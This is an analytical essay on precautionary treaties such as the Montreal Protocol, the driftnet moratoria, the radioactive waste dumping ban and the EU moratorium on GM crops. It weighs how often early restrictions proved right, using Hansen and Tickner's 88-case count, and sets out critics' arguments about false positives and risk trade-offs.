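# Precautionary treaties adopted before the science was settled, and what later science found

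## What these regimes restricted and how later science can judge them

A precautionary restriction is a ban, moratorium or limit that governments place on an activity before scientists agree that it causes the harm people fear. Most such restrictions are national, but in a few cases states have acted together through a regime, meaning a treaty, a UN resolution or some other set of shared rules. Several of these regimes are now decades old, and researchers have since learned a good deal about the activities they covered. We can therefore ask how often governments that moved early turned out to be right, and what was lost when they were wrong. Governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence, whose dangers experts dispute.

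### The four regimes

One of the four regimes protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then the standard coolants and spray-can propellants, and halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. Public health experts had warned that a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

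Driftnets hang like curtains in the open sea and entangle whatever swims into them. By 1989 more than a thousand vessels were fishing the high seas with large driftnets, some at least 48 kilometres long. The nets also killed seabirds, marine mammals and unwanted fish. The UN General Assembly recommended moratoria on the practice in *Resolution 44/225* (1989). *Resolution 46/215* (1991) called for a worldwide moratorium by the end of 1992.

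The London Convention, a 1972 treaty on dumping at sea, covered radioactive waste. Its parties had already banned the dumping of high-level waste, the most intensely radioactive kind, and the *Amendments to the Annexes to the Convention* (1993) extended the ban to nearly all other radioactive waste. The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) covers genetically modified crops, but the best-known restriction on them is a pause on new approvals in the European Union, which no government ever wrote into law.

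| Activity | Instrument and date | Restriction | Feared harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Freeze, then cuts, in CFCs; freeze in halons | Loss of ozone, leading to skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage |
| High-seas driftnets | UN General Assembly resolutions, 1989 and 1991 | Moratorium on large driftnets by the end of 1992 | Depleted fish stocks; deaths of seabirds and marine mammals |
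| Radioactive waste at sea | Amendment to the London Convention, 1993 | Ban on dumping waste of every level | Contamination of the sea, its wildlife and people |
| Genetically modified crops | Unwritten EU moratorium, from 1998 or 1999; Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | No new EU approvals; importing countries may refuse shipments | Damage to biodiversity; risks to human health |

These instruments differ greatly in legal force. The Montreal Protocol and the London amendment are treaty rules that bind the states that accept them. The Montreal Protocol, which entered into force on 1 January 1989, required each party to hold its consumption of CFCs to the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could take ten years longer. A two-thirds majority of the parties could cancel the final cut if those parties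 also accounted for two-thirds of consumption. The parties also agreed to reassess all the controls in the light of new science, beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that.

The London amendment has a slower review schedule. Parties must complete a scientific study of radioactive wastes other than high-level waste within 25 years, review the ban, and repeat both every 25 years. The parties exempted material with only trace radioactivity from the ban. *Amendments to the annexes of the above-mentioned Convention* (1993), in the United Nations' treaty record, lists Russia as the only party for which the radioactive waste ban did not take effect in February 1994. Russia accepted the ban later, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that it then covered all 81 parties.

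The driftnet measures have no comparable legal force, because General Assembly resolutions do not in themselves bind UN members (Salem Press, *Great Events from History*). Resolution 46/215, the UN General Assembly's *Resolution on Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1991), did have broad political support and passed without a vote. The Assembly's 1989 resolution had allowed driftnet fishing to continue in any region where the states concerned had jointly analysed sound data and put effective conservation measures in place. The 1991 resolution did not repeat that exemption.

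The restrictions on genetically modified crops are the hardest to define. The Cartagena Protocol bans no crop. The exporting side must notify the importing country before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. That country can then approve the import, refuse it or ask for more information, and its silence does not count as consent. The EU moratorium began earlier. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe it as a political decision by member states to withhold approvals until they could agree on a more rigorous system.

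The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panel called it "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it. Five member states, the European Commission or both had held up approvals through their actions or omissions, according to the summary on InforMEA, an environmental law portal. The panel also classed the moratorium as a procedural decision to delay, not a health or safety measure under trade law. Accounts of its dates differ. The complaining countries put the start at October 1998, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* reports that the panel found a moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003. Reuters reported in *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed* (2006) that it had lasted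 six years from 1998.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle holds that governments may act before the evidence is complete. The Montreal negotiators wrote of "precautionary measures" in their preamble in 1987, before the principle had a standard wording. Morris (2021), in *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle*, traces part of that history to a petition that pressed US regulators to protect the ozone layer long before the science was certain. The parties to the London Convention recalled their earlier resolution on a "precautionary approach". The General Assembly did not use the word "precautionary" in either driftnet resolution. The principle still has no universally accepted definition (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2015), but most writers sort its many versions into weak and strong forms.

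The weak form of the principle holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay. The usual example is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which 172 countries adopted by consensus in 1992. Under Principle 15, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". This rules out one argument for waiting but leaves governments free to wait for other reasons, such as expense. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of strong precaution, accepts the weak form and considers it a truism.

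The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defines it in two parts: regulators should presume in favour of restricting an activity that poses serious threats to health or the environment, even when they do not fully understand those threats, and the proponent must overcome that presumption. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is similar but does not require the threat to be serious. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that proponents have to show safety to an agreed standard, though the strong form is commonly misread as requiring absolute proof. Drug approval in the United States already works this way, since a manufacturer must satisfy the regulator before it can sell a new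 medicine.

The difference matters most when research is inconclusive. Under the weak form, a government may restrict the activity or allow it, while under the strong form the restriction stays until someone produces better evidence of safety.

The four regimes differ in how strong a form of precaution they took. The Cartagena Protocol is closer to the weak form. Its parties cited Principle 15 and agreed that a lack of scientific certainty does not prevent a country from deciding on an import, but the protocol does not oblige the country to refuse. The General Assembly came near the strong form in its 1991 driftnet resolution. It observed that states reviewing the data had "failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact", which amounts to asking for evidence of harmlessness. It also considered the earlier concerns confirmed, so it did not rely on the burden of proof alone. The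 EU moratorium arguably went beyond both forms, because it applied to every pending application and a company could not end it by submitting better data on its own crop.

European courts have also made precaution easier to invoke. Purnhagen and Wesseler, in *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle*, note that the definition in EU case law omits Principle 15's reference to irreversible damage, which they regard as a misuse of the original idea. Their objection applies to genetically modified crops, whose irreversible costs, they argue, have remained speculative.

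### Two ways of being wrong

Governments that decide under uncertainty can make two kinds of mistake. They can restrict something harmless (a false positive) or fail to act on early warnings of a real danger (a false negative). Asbestos is a standard example of a false negative. Governments disregarded the warnings because the harm had not been proven, and by the time researchers had established the link with lung disease, it was too late to prevent severe damage.

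| | The activity poses the feared risk | The activity does not pose the feared risk |
|---|---|---|
| **States restrict it** | Justified restriction | False positive: people lose the benefits of a harmless activity |
| **States leave it alone** | False negative: the harm occurs despite early warnings | Justified permission |

The terms come from statistics, where researchers test whether two things are connected. Scientists ordinarily take more care to avoid false positives than false negatives, because a mistaken claim, once accepted, can mislead others for a long time. Regulators have reason to weigh the errors differently, since a false belief that a substance is safe can be disastrous. But unless the evidence improves, they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A regulator who acts on weaker signs of danger will miss fewer real hazards but ban more harmless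 products.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into the table's four cells. Some activities do a little harm, but far less than people feared, and others turn out to be dangerous for a reason nobody had raised. In many cases the evidence never becomes conclusive. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, therefore count a restriction as a false positive only when later evidence shows with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. By that standard, a disputed case cannot yet be placed in the table, and a lack of proof of harm is not enough to put it in the right-hand column.

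### Three questions for a later verdict

The table also hides something that matters for treaties in particular. Its upper left cell holds every restriction on a real danger, including those that came too late, that states ignored, or that cost more than the harm they prevented. A later verdict, meaning what the evidence gathered after adoption shows about the harm, can answer three separate questions:

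1. Was the feared harm real?
2. Did the restriction prevent it?
3. Was the restriction worth its cost?

The harm was real if the activity would have done the damage people feared, at the scale on which they expected it to continue. Researchers can test this with laboratory work, monitoring of places where the activity went on, and data from before the ban. A successful ban makes their work harder because nobody can then observe the activity's effects at full scale. The size of the harm also matters. Evidence that driftnets kill dolphins, for instance, does not by itself establish that they threaten a dolphin population.

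To find out whether a restriction prevented harm, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it. They usually do this with a model, and the answer depends on what they assume people would otherwise have done. In three cases, the official texts indicate that some of the decline in the activity came before the final rule, so a fair estimate cannot credit the rule with all of it. The Montreal negotiators noted that some countries and regions had already taken measures against CFCs. The General Assembly welcomed the end of large-scale driftnet fishing in the South Pacific ahead of the date it had recommended. The parties to the London Convention had suspended all dumping of radioactive waste years before they banned it. States may also fail to comply with a restriction, or the harm may move elsewhere, as it could if waste kept out of the sea leaked from a store on land.

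Whether a restriction did more good than harm is the hardest of these questions to settle, because the answer depends on values as well as evidence. The drawbacks include spending by firms and governments on compliance, any harm from substitutes, and the forgone benefit, which is the good that the activity would have done if states had allowed it. The diplomats knew about such drawbacks. The General Assembly conceded in 1991 that a driftnet moratorium would hurt the communities that depended on the fishery, and the parties to the Cartagena Protocol acknowledged that biotechnology had "great potential for human wellbeing". The benefits of a restriction include the harm avoided and, in some cases, option value, which is the gain from putting off an irreversible step until people know more. Purnhagen and Wesseler use a simple economic model to show that waiting can be the better choice even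 when going ahead at once has a positive expected value, provided that the loss it might avoid is large enough. A restriction on an activity that later proves harmless may therefore have had some value when governments adopted it, though the forgone benefit grows for as long as they keep it in place.

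## The view that early action has usually been right

Some supporters of precaution argue from the historical record. They say that governments have often ignored good warnings, with serious consequences, and have seldom restricted something that later proved harmless. If so, a government facing a new and disputed danger should expect to do better by acting early than by waiting. The fullest version of this argument is in two collections of case histories that the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published as *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2001 and 2013.

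### The record of ignored warnings

The 2001 volume has 14 case studies, on hazards such as asbestos, benzene and PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. *Twelve late lessons* explains that the volume's editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators and others then did about it. The editors concluded that governments had ignored early warnings and even some "loud and late" ones. The 2013 volume added leaded petrol, mercury, DDT and others. Senior public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but the industry kept a near-monopoly on research into it until the 1970s.

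In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee counts only five examples of precautionary action among the 34 case studies in the two volumes. These are the European bans on hormones in cattle feed and on some antibiotics used to fatten farm animals, French bans on a pesticide and on the chemical TBT, and Europe's rules on genetically modified organisms. In three other case studies, regulators acted quickly, but only after people had been harmed. Between four and seven cases of rare cancers or lowered sperm counts were enough to prompt action on the drug DES, the industrial chemical vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. Gee estimates that late action on known hazards has led to millions of deaths worldwide and heavy economic losses.

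Supporters of this view attribute the delays partly to money. In virtually every case in the two volumes, firms believed that carrying on would be profitable, largely because other people would bear the cost of the damage. Public funders also spent far more on developing new technologies than on checking their safety. Of the €28.5 billion that the EU budgeted for research on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, about 3 percent went to studying possible hazards.

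The ordinary standards of science are another part of the explanation. The paper *Late lessons from early warnings: towards precaution and realism in research and policy* discusses the Bradford Hill criteria, a checklist health researchers use to judge whether one thing causes another. Meeting a criterion strengthens the case that an effect exists, but failing to meet it does not strengthen the case that there is no effect. Regulators who overlook this may mistake weak evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

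The case histories show that long delays have happened many times and have done great damage, but not how common such delays are, because nobody chose the cases at random. Every case in the 2001 volume was a false negative. The European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit false positives, but its editors found none suitable. For the 2013 volume, the editors took advice on topics from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health, among others. The five cases of precautionary action are not all clear successes, since another chapter of the 2013 volume classes the risk from GMOs as unresolved.

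### Testing 88 alleged mistakes

That chapter, by Hansen and Tickner, reports the main attempt to count errors in the other direction. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner first published the count six years earlier, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). To collect the critics' own examples, they searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false positives, most from a handful of books by writers such as Aaron Wildavsky, a leading critic of precaution. For 28 of the 88 they cite a single catalogue, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which begins with a 1959 alarm over cranberries.

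A case had to meet two conditions to count as a genuine false positive:

1. Regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it. Bans, restrictions and labelling rules all qualified, but a decision to do more research did not.
2. Later evidence cleared the activity with at least "high confidence".

"High confidence" comes from a scale developed for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where it means 67 to 95 percent. To judge the evidence, the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization and the IPCC. If they found no recent one, they used reviews by national bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration or Britain's Royal Society, and if there were none of those, they searched peer-reviewed journals. When expert bodies disagreed, the researchers tended to reject the claim that a case was a false positive,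 unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement that supported the claim.

Only four of the 88 cases passed. The full list of cases breaks down as follows.

| Category | Reason for placing a case there | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | Uncertain hazard or exposure, or disputed evidence | 32 | GMOs; mobile phones |
| Real risk | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | 28 | Ozone loss; acid rain; global warming |
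| Unregulated alarm | No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism; coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The activity poses some other risk | 7 | Nuclear power; hair dyes and cancer |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk may create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Both conditions met | 4 | Swine flu; saccharin; food irradiation; southern corn leaf blight |

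Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted.

The list covers the subjects of only two of the four international regimes. It includes ozone loss because critics had called it a false alarm in 1994, and Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk. They place GMOs among the unresolved cases, along with a separate entry on whether insect-resistant maize harms monarch butterflies. The list omits high-seas driftnets and the dumping of radioactive waste at sea. The entry closest to waste dumping is nuclear power. Hansen and Tickner argue that people who disputed the criticisms of nuclear power focused too narrowly on reactor accidents and the health of people living nearby, and ignored other problems, including waste. Their evidence on waste concerns storage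 on land, so it doesn't show whether dumping at sea was dangerous.

### The four confirmed false positives

All four cases come from the United States. The most expensive began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu similar to the virus that caused the 1918–19 pandemic. One died. New strains had always led to major epidemics before, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. One expert adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the signs of an epidemic were clearer. The advisory committee never properly debated the idea.

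About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The disease affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came. The federal government had spent over $100 million on the programme, and the 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost it a similar amount.

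The other three mistakes did less obvious damage. In 1977 US authorities decided to require a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now agree that it does not cause bladder cancer in humans. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had more maize planted because it expected southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The blight returned but was much milder, probably because of the weather.

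Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill pests and bacteria, is the closest of the four to a ban. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and gave no new approvals until the early 1980s. In 1981 a WHO review found that food irradiated at doses up to 10 kilograys was safe to eat. Nobody has fully estimated what the delay cost. The Department of Agriculture calculated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs, and that treating a tenth of American poultry could save up to $50 million a year.

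Hansen and Tickner defend most of these decisions as reasonable on the evidence of the time. They add that false positives may do less lasting damage than false negatives, because regulators can quickly discover that they have gone too far, and that these four led to useful research and innovation. The swine flu programme fits that description, since its error was clear within one winter and it left behind a national system for tracking disease. Food irradiation is a weaker example. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene could have prevented much of the same illness, which is a fair reason to think that less was lost by not irradiating food than it seems, but they do not measure how much illness better hygiene did prevent.

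The four cases are also an odd guide to restrictions, because in two of them the government vaccinated people or planted maize and did not limit anything. A treaty may be much slower to correct than a national programme, as the 25-year review cycle for the radioactive waste ban suggests.

### How much weight the count can bear

The sample should have favoured the critics, since they chose the examples. They had years to collect cases of needless regulation, yet their lists included ozone loss, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The study therefore seriously weakens the critics' evidence, even if it misclassified several cases.

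Hansen and colleagues collected allegations of error, so the four they upheld out of 88 do not show how often governments err. Estimating that rate would require a list of precautionary measures drawn up without regard to how they turned out. The true rate could be lower than four in 88, because nobody alleges that an obviously justified restriction was a mistake, so most such restrictions never reached their list. It could also be higher, because critics write about famous scares, and when a regulator quietly refuses a useful product there may be no controversy to record.

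The count also depends heavily on the 32 unresolved cases, none of which counts as an error. If later evidence cleared eight of them, and regulators had acted in each, the number of false positives would triple. Leaving a disputed case open is fair, but proof of safety is rare. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic to humans" category. Their treatment of mobile phones suggests that in practice they wanted more than 67 percent confidence. Most expert reviews had concluded that phones were probably harmless over less than ten years of use, but Hansen and Tickner left the case open because little was known about longer use.

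People who hold this view set a lower bar for calling a risk real. They count acid rain as a real risk because a 1996 US government assessment found damage to certain highly sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states. The same assessment found no known harm to most forests. These findings show that acid rain did some damage, but they do not establish that the damage was as great as people had feared.

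Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticizes this category more broadly. He welcomes testing precaution against its record but argues that the researchers called many highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says they sometimes treated a statistical association as a proven cause, and sometimes treated the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that regulators use for safety as true values. They also counted a company's contamination of its own product as a reason to call the risk real. Cox argues that even a non-existent risk could pass as real under such criteria, which may be why the researchers found so few false positives.

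In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that sorting the cases involves judgement and that other researchers might arrive at a different number. They say they made their categories as transparent as possible so that others could repeat the exercise, and that with so many cases they remain confident in the main result. This is a reasonable answer to objections about a few borderline cases, but a weaker one to Cox, who objects to the criteria themselves. Applying the same lenient criteria to more cases would not remove the bias.

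Hansen and Tickner also apply some of their rules inconsistently, and one case matters for GMOs. They write in a footnote that the halt to nuclear construction in the United States could be struck off the list as an "unregulated alarm", because the moratorium was only de facto. By that rule, the EU's unwritten moratorium on GMO approvals could never count as a false positive, however safe the crops proved. The rule makes some sense for nuclear power, because American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, mostly for financial reasons and more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident. In the EU, however, governments and the Commission held up the approvals. Their conduct was much closer to the FDA's over food irradiation, where Hansen and Tickner do count a failure to approve as a false positive.

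The seven cases with "too narrow a definition of risk" raise a similar difficulty. The authors' definition refers only to the risk "originally suspected", so an activity that turned out to be dangerous for some other reason should still qualify, but they exclude such cases. Yet they count food irradiation, limiting the case to consumer health because they could not rule out dangers to workers or from terrorism.

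The researchers set aside the six risk-risk trade-offs, and so leave out the new dangers a restriction can create, which critics such as John Graham consider central. A ban on nitrites, for instance, might have prevented some cancers but made botulism from cured meat more likely. US regulators avoided the dilemma by lowering the permitted amount and requiring additives that block the formation of carcinogens. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner later examined many alleged trade-offs in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (2008) and judged that only a few were genuine, often because safer alternatives had been available. Graham and his co-author Jonathan Wiener disagreed. Hansen and Tickner answered them in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective* (2008), and Graham and Wiener replied in *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs* (2008). Trade-offs are relevant to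 whether a restriction was worthwhile, which the 88-case count was not designed to settle.

A count based on a different sample supports this view much less. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier researcher's list, which was not a list of alleged mistakes. With decades of hindsight, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. Mazur counted warnings, not restrictions, and governments presumably ignored some of the mistaken ones, so his figures do not contradict the 88-case study, but they do show that false alarms were common in that period. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions proved right more often than those from officials or campaigners.

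Mazur was also more willing to treat a case as settled, writing that research does not support the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia. The 88-case study lists electromagnetic fields as unresolved.

Hansen and Tickner offer two explanations for the scarcity of false positives. One is that some industries deliberately spread claims of over-regulation, which would fill the literature with bad examples. The other is that regulators already try hard to avoid false positives. Courts review their decisions, cost-benefit rules constrain them, and the process is so slow that they can seldom act on an uncertain hazard. If the second explanation is correct, it limits what supporters of precaution can conclude from the count. The few restrictions that survived this process probably had better evidence behind them than those that did not, so governments that required less evidence should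 expect a larger share of mistakes.

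## The view that precaution errs often and hides its costs

Critics of precaution have another explanation for why so few false positives come to light. They think mistaken restrictions are common but the people they harm rarely know it, so the mistakes never appear on a list like the one Hansen and Tickner examined. They also argue that a restriction can leave people less safe even when the danger is real. Few of these critics reject precaution altogether, and their concessions make their arguments easier to judge.

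### Wildavsky's case for learning from error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought that societies become safer mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. Wildavsky, in *Anticipation versus Resilience*, contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, as a government does when it forbids the sale of a drug. Resilience means coping with dangers once they have appeared, as a drug industry does when it develops treatments for new diseases. The case for relying mostly on resilience has four steps:

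1. Regulators seldom know enough to anticipate well. They need to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse.
2. The harms that might occur are endless compared with those that do. A government that guards against all of them will spend most of its effort on dangers that never arrive.
3. People find faults by using things. The first models of a new technology are rarely reliable, and if there are fewer trials, more of the faults go uncorrected.
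4. Wealth, knowledge and capable organisations help against almost any danger, including those nobody predicted. Money spent on preventing imagined harms is no longer available for real ones.

Wildavsky (1979) defended this position in a letter, *Trial Without Error*, days after the Three Mile Island accident, which many people thought had refuted it. Wildavsky also argued that heavy safety requirements drive out small firms and leave a few large organisations that all respond to trouble in the same way, so when one makes a mistake, they all do. For this reason, Wildavsky wanted the United States to keep several sources of energy, and would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the others.

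He still wanted governments to anticipate and guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms. The letter says that leaving everything to resilience would overload society's ability to respond. He offered no rule for balancing anticipation with resilience.

Part of the evidence is that richer people live longer. An article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky for Econlib, an economics website, repeats the lawyer Peter Huber's calculation that a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review of Aaron Wildavsky's main book, concludes that a rule costing consumers $50 million for each life it saves probably causes more deaths than it prevents. That may be true of very expensive rules, but income and health go together for many reasons, so the comparison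 does not show how much health people lose when a particular rule makes them slightly poorer.

Trial and error also works only if somebody notices the error. Drivers who used leaded petrol could not detect the damage themselves, and few researchers outside the industry were looking for it. Wildavsky's argument is strongest for harms that appear quickly, affect few people and can be undone, and much weaker for harms like the loss of the ozone layer.

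### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong precaution is illogical because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. He defines a strong rule as one that requires regulators to restrict an activity whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk of harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the restriction is expensive. But restrictions create plausible risks too. They may deprive people of something that would have kept them alive, or push them towards a more dangerous substitute, so the same rule also forbids the restriction.

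The most familiar example is drug approval, where long testing protects patients from bad medicines but also delays good ones, a problem known as the "drug lag". Sunstein asks whether long testing or faster approval is the precautionary policy. Ground-level ozone raises a similar question. This pollutant probably damages health even at low concentrations, but there is also evidence that it reduces cataracts and skin cancer.

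His figures on arsenic show how little the principle helps with an ordinary decision. In 2001 the US government was considering lowering the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The change would cost more than $200 million a year and save between five and 112 lives a year, or very roughly $2 million to $40 million per life. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) feared that the expense would make some people abandon local water systems for private wells, whose water can contain even more arsenic. A regulator could reasonably decide either way, but would have to compare the risks first.

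Sunstein thinks people find the principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. Most people dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they notice what a new technology might take away more than what they would miss without it. Purnhagen and Wesseler add that this gives a technology's opponents an advantage in public debate, because its supporters must promise more than one unit of benefit to offset each unit of irreversible cost.

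The charge that precaution leads to paralysis depends on applying the rule to regulation as well as to the regulated activity. Defenders of strong precaution can avoid the contradiction by applying the rule only to serious threats from the proposed activity, as Sachs does. They then have to explain why a death caused by a restriction should count for less than a death caused by a product. Some may answer that a government can lift a ban, while a new product can do irreversible damage, but later approval of a medicine does not help people who died waiting for it.

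The argument is weaker against the four treaty regimes than against the precautionary principle. In each case, states restricted one activity and were free to consider what would replace it. They could adopt any of these restrictions without contradicting themselves, though the restriction could still be a mistake.

### Restrictions that replace one risk with another

Graham and Wiener turned the idea of substitute risks into a method in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. They distinguish the target risk, which regulators set out to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the regulation creates or increases. They argue that regulators should aim to reduce the total of both.

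*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) compares the harms caused by regulation with iatrogenic injuries, which are injuries caused by medical treatment. The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined over 30,000 hospital records in New York State and found that treatment had injured patients in 3.7 percent of hospital stays. About 14 percent of those injuries were fatal. Doctors are expected to count and reduce such injuries, though nobody concludes that hospitals should close. Wiener wants regulators to count and reduce the harms that regulation causes.

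Airbags are his clearest case. US regulators estimated in 1997 that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Driver-side airbags saved almost 80 people for each one they killed, and passenger-side airbags only about five. Weakening the airbags of the time would have protected more children but saved fewer adults. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) describes how regulators avoided this trade-off by putting children in the back seat and introducing airbags that adjust to the passenger.

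Graham and Wiener argue that regulators overlook such effects because an agency usually has one mission and limited legal powers, and the side effects often fall within another agency's field or on people nobody has consulted. This is plausible, but it does not establish how often the side effects outweigh the benefits. Wiener considered it "almost sure" that three decades of American risk regulation had helped more than it had hurt. He added that this is hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened under different rules, and that some claims about trade-offs were no doubt exaggerated.

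Hansen and colleagues judged that few alleged trade-offs were genuine, but they also found that regulators could often have foreseen the new risk and avoided it. In some cases regulators had ignored it for reasons the researchers could not discover. These findings partly support Graham and Wiener, because a side effect that regulators could have avoided but did not still harms people. The two sides disagree more about how to classify past cases than about what regulators should do, since both want them to look for side effects before they act.

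Wiener has also conceded that some catastrophes would be too rare to learn from and too destructive to survive. He regards these as the strongest case for acting in advance, provided that governments check whether the precaution could itself lead to a catastrophe.

### The people a ban would have helped

When a government permits a dangerous product, the victims can often be identified, and some of them sue. A ban on a useful product also causes some people to die or stay ill, but nobody can say which ones. Reason's reviewer makes this point about the lives that people would save by keeping their money, saying they are real, "though we can never know how or whose". An official may therefore face an inquiry for approving a bad drug, but probably not for delaying a good one.

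The same asymmetry distorts any tally of past decisions. To count a restriction as a false positive, researchers need good evidence that the activity was safe, and much of that evidence comes from people who have been exposed to it. A ban ends the exposure and removes most of the reason to pay for studies, since firms gain little from research on something they cannot sell. A mistaken ban is therefore likely to remain "unresolved", while a mistaken permission is easier to detect because people go on using the product and the damage accumulates.

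An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose governments ban 100 products and 30 of the bans are mistakes. Researchers eventually clear one in five of the harmless products and confirm the danger of half the harmful ones.

| | Mistaken bans | Justified bans | All bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Clear verdict | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Unresolved | 24 | 35 | 59 |

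The settled cases alone would show six mistakes in 41, an error rate of about 15 percent, while the true rate under these assumptions is 30 percent. With other assumptions the gap could be smaller, or the settled cases could even overstate the error rate, because a justified ban also prevents the injuries that would have proved it right. The asymmetry is a good reason to distrust a low count of errors, but we cannot calculate the true number from it.

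Saccharin, one of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives, fits the critics' account well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to ban the sweetener in the 1970s. It put the additional lifetime risk at between one in 100,000 and one in ten million, according to NCEAS, an American ecology research centre. After a public outcry, Congress passed a law to keep saccharin legal. Americans kept consuming it, so researchers could still study its users before they cleared it. If the ban had gone ahead, saccharin might well be among the unresolved cases.

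Bans did not stop evidence from emerging in the other three cases either. Events settled the swine flu and corn blight questions within a year or so, and laboratories could keep testing irradiated food while the FDA withheld approval.

The problem should be worst for a ban that every country obeys. If only some governments restrict an activity, researchers can study it elsewhere, as they could with genetically modified crops during the EU moratorium. After a worldwide ban, they have to rely on laboratory work and earlier data.

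Economists can try to estimate the harm done by precaution with models, and Purnhagen and Wesseler cite several estimates of the costs of delaying genetically modified crops. But the harm is also easy to exaggerate because its victims can't be counted. In *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle*, Miller and Conko blame the precautionary principle for tens of thousands of deaths. Any such figure depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the principle, and deserves as much scrutiny as a campaigner's estimate of the deaths a chemical might cause.

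### Hidden harms and inflated costs

Supporters of precaution reply that people overlook the harms of permitted products too. If the FDA had been right about saccharin, the sweetener would have caused about 2,300 extra cancers over the lifetimes of the 227 million Americans alive in 1980, even if all of them had faced the highest risk in the agency's range. That is some 30 a year, at a time when cancer was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. No doctor would have noticed the difference, and nobody could have identified the victims, just as nobody can identify the people who die because a drug is delayed.

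Exposure also doesn't produce evidence unless someone looks for it. The European Environment Agency reports that the US Department of Agriculture spent $1.8 billion on biotechnology research between 1992 and 2002, about 1 percent of it on studying risks. 26 American academics complained that they could not study genetically modified seeds properly because companies controlled access to them.

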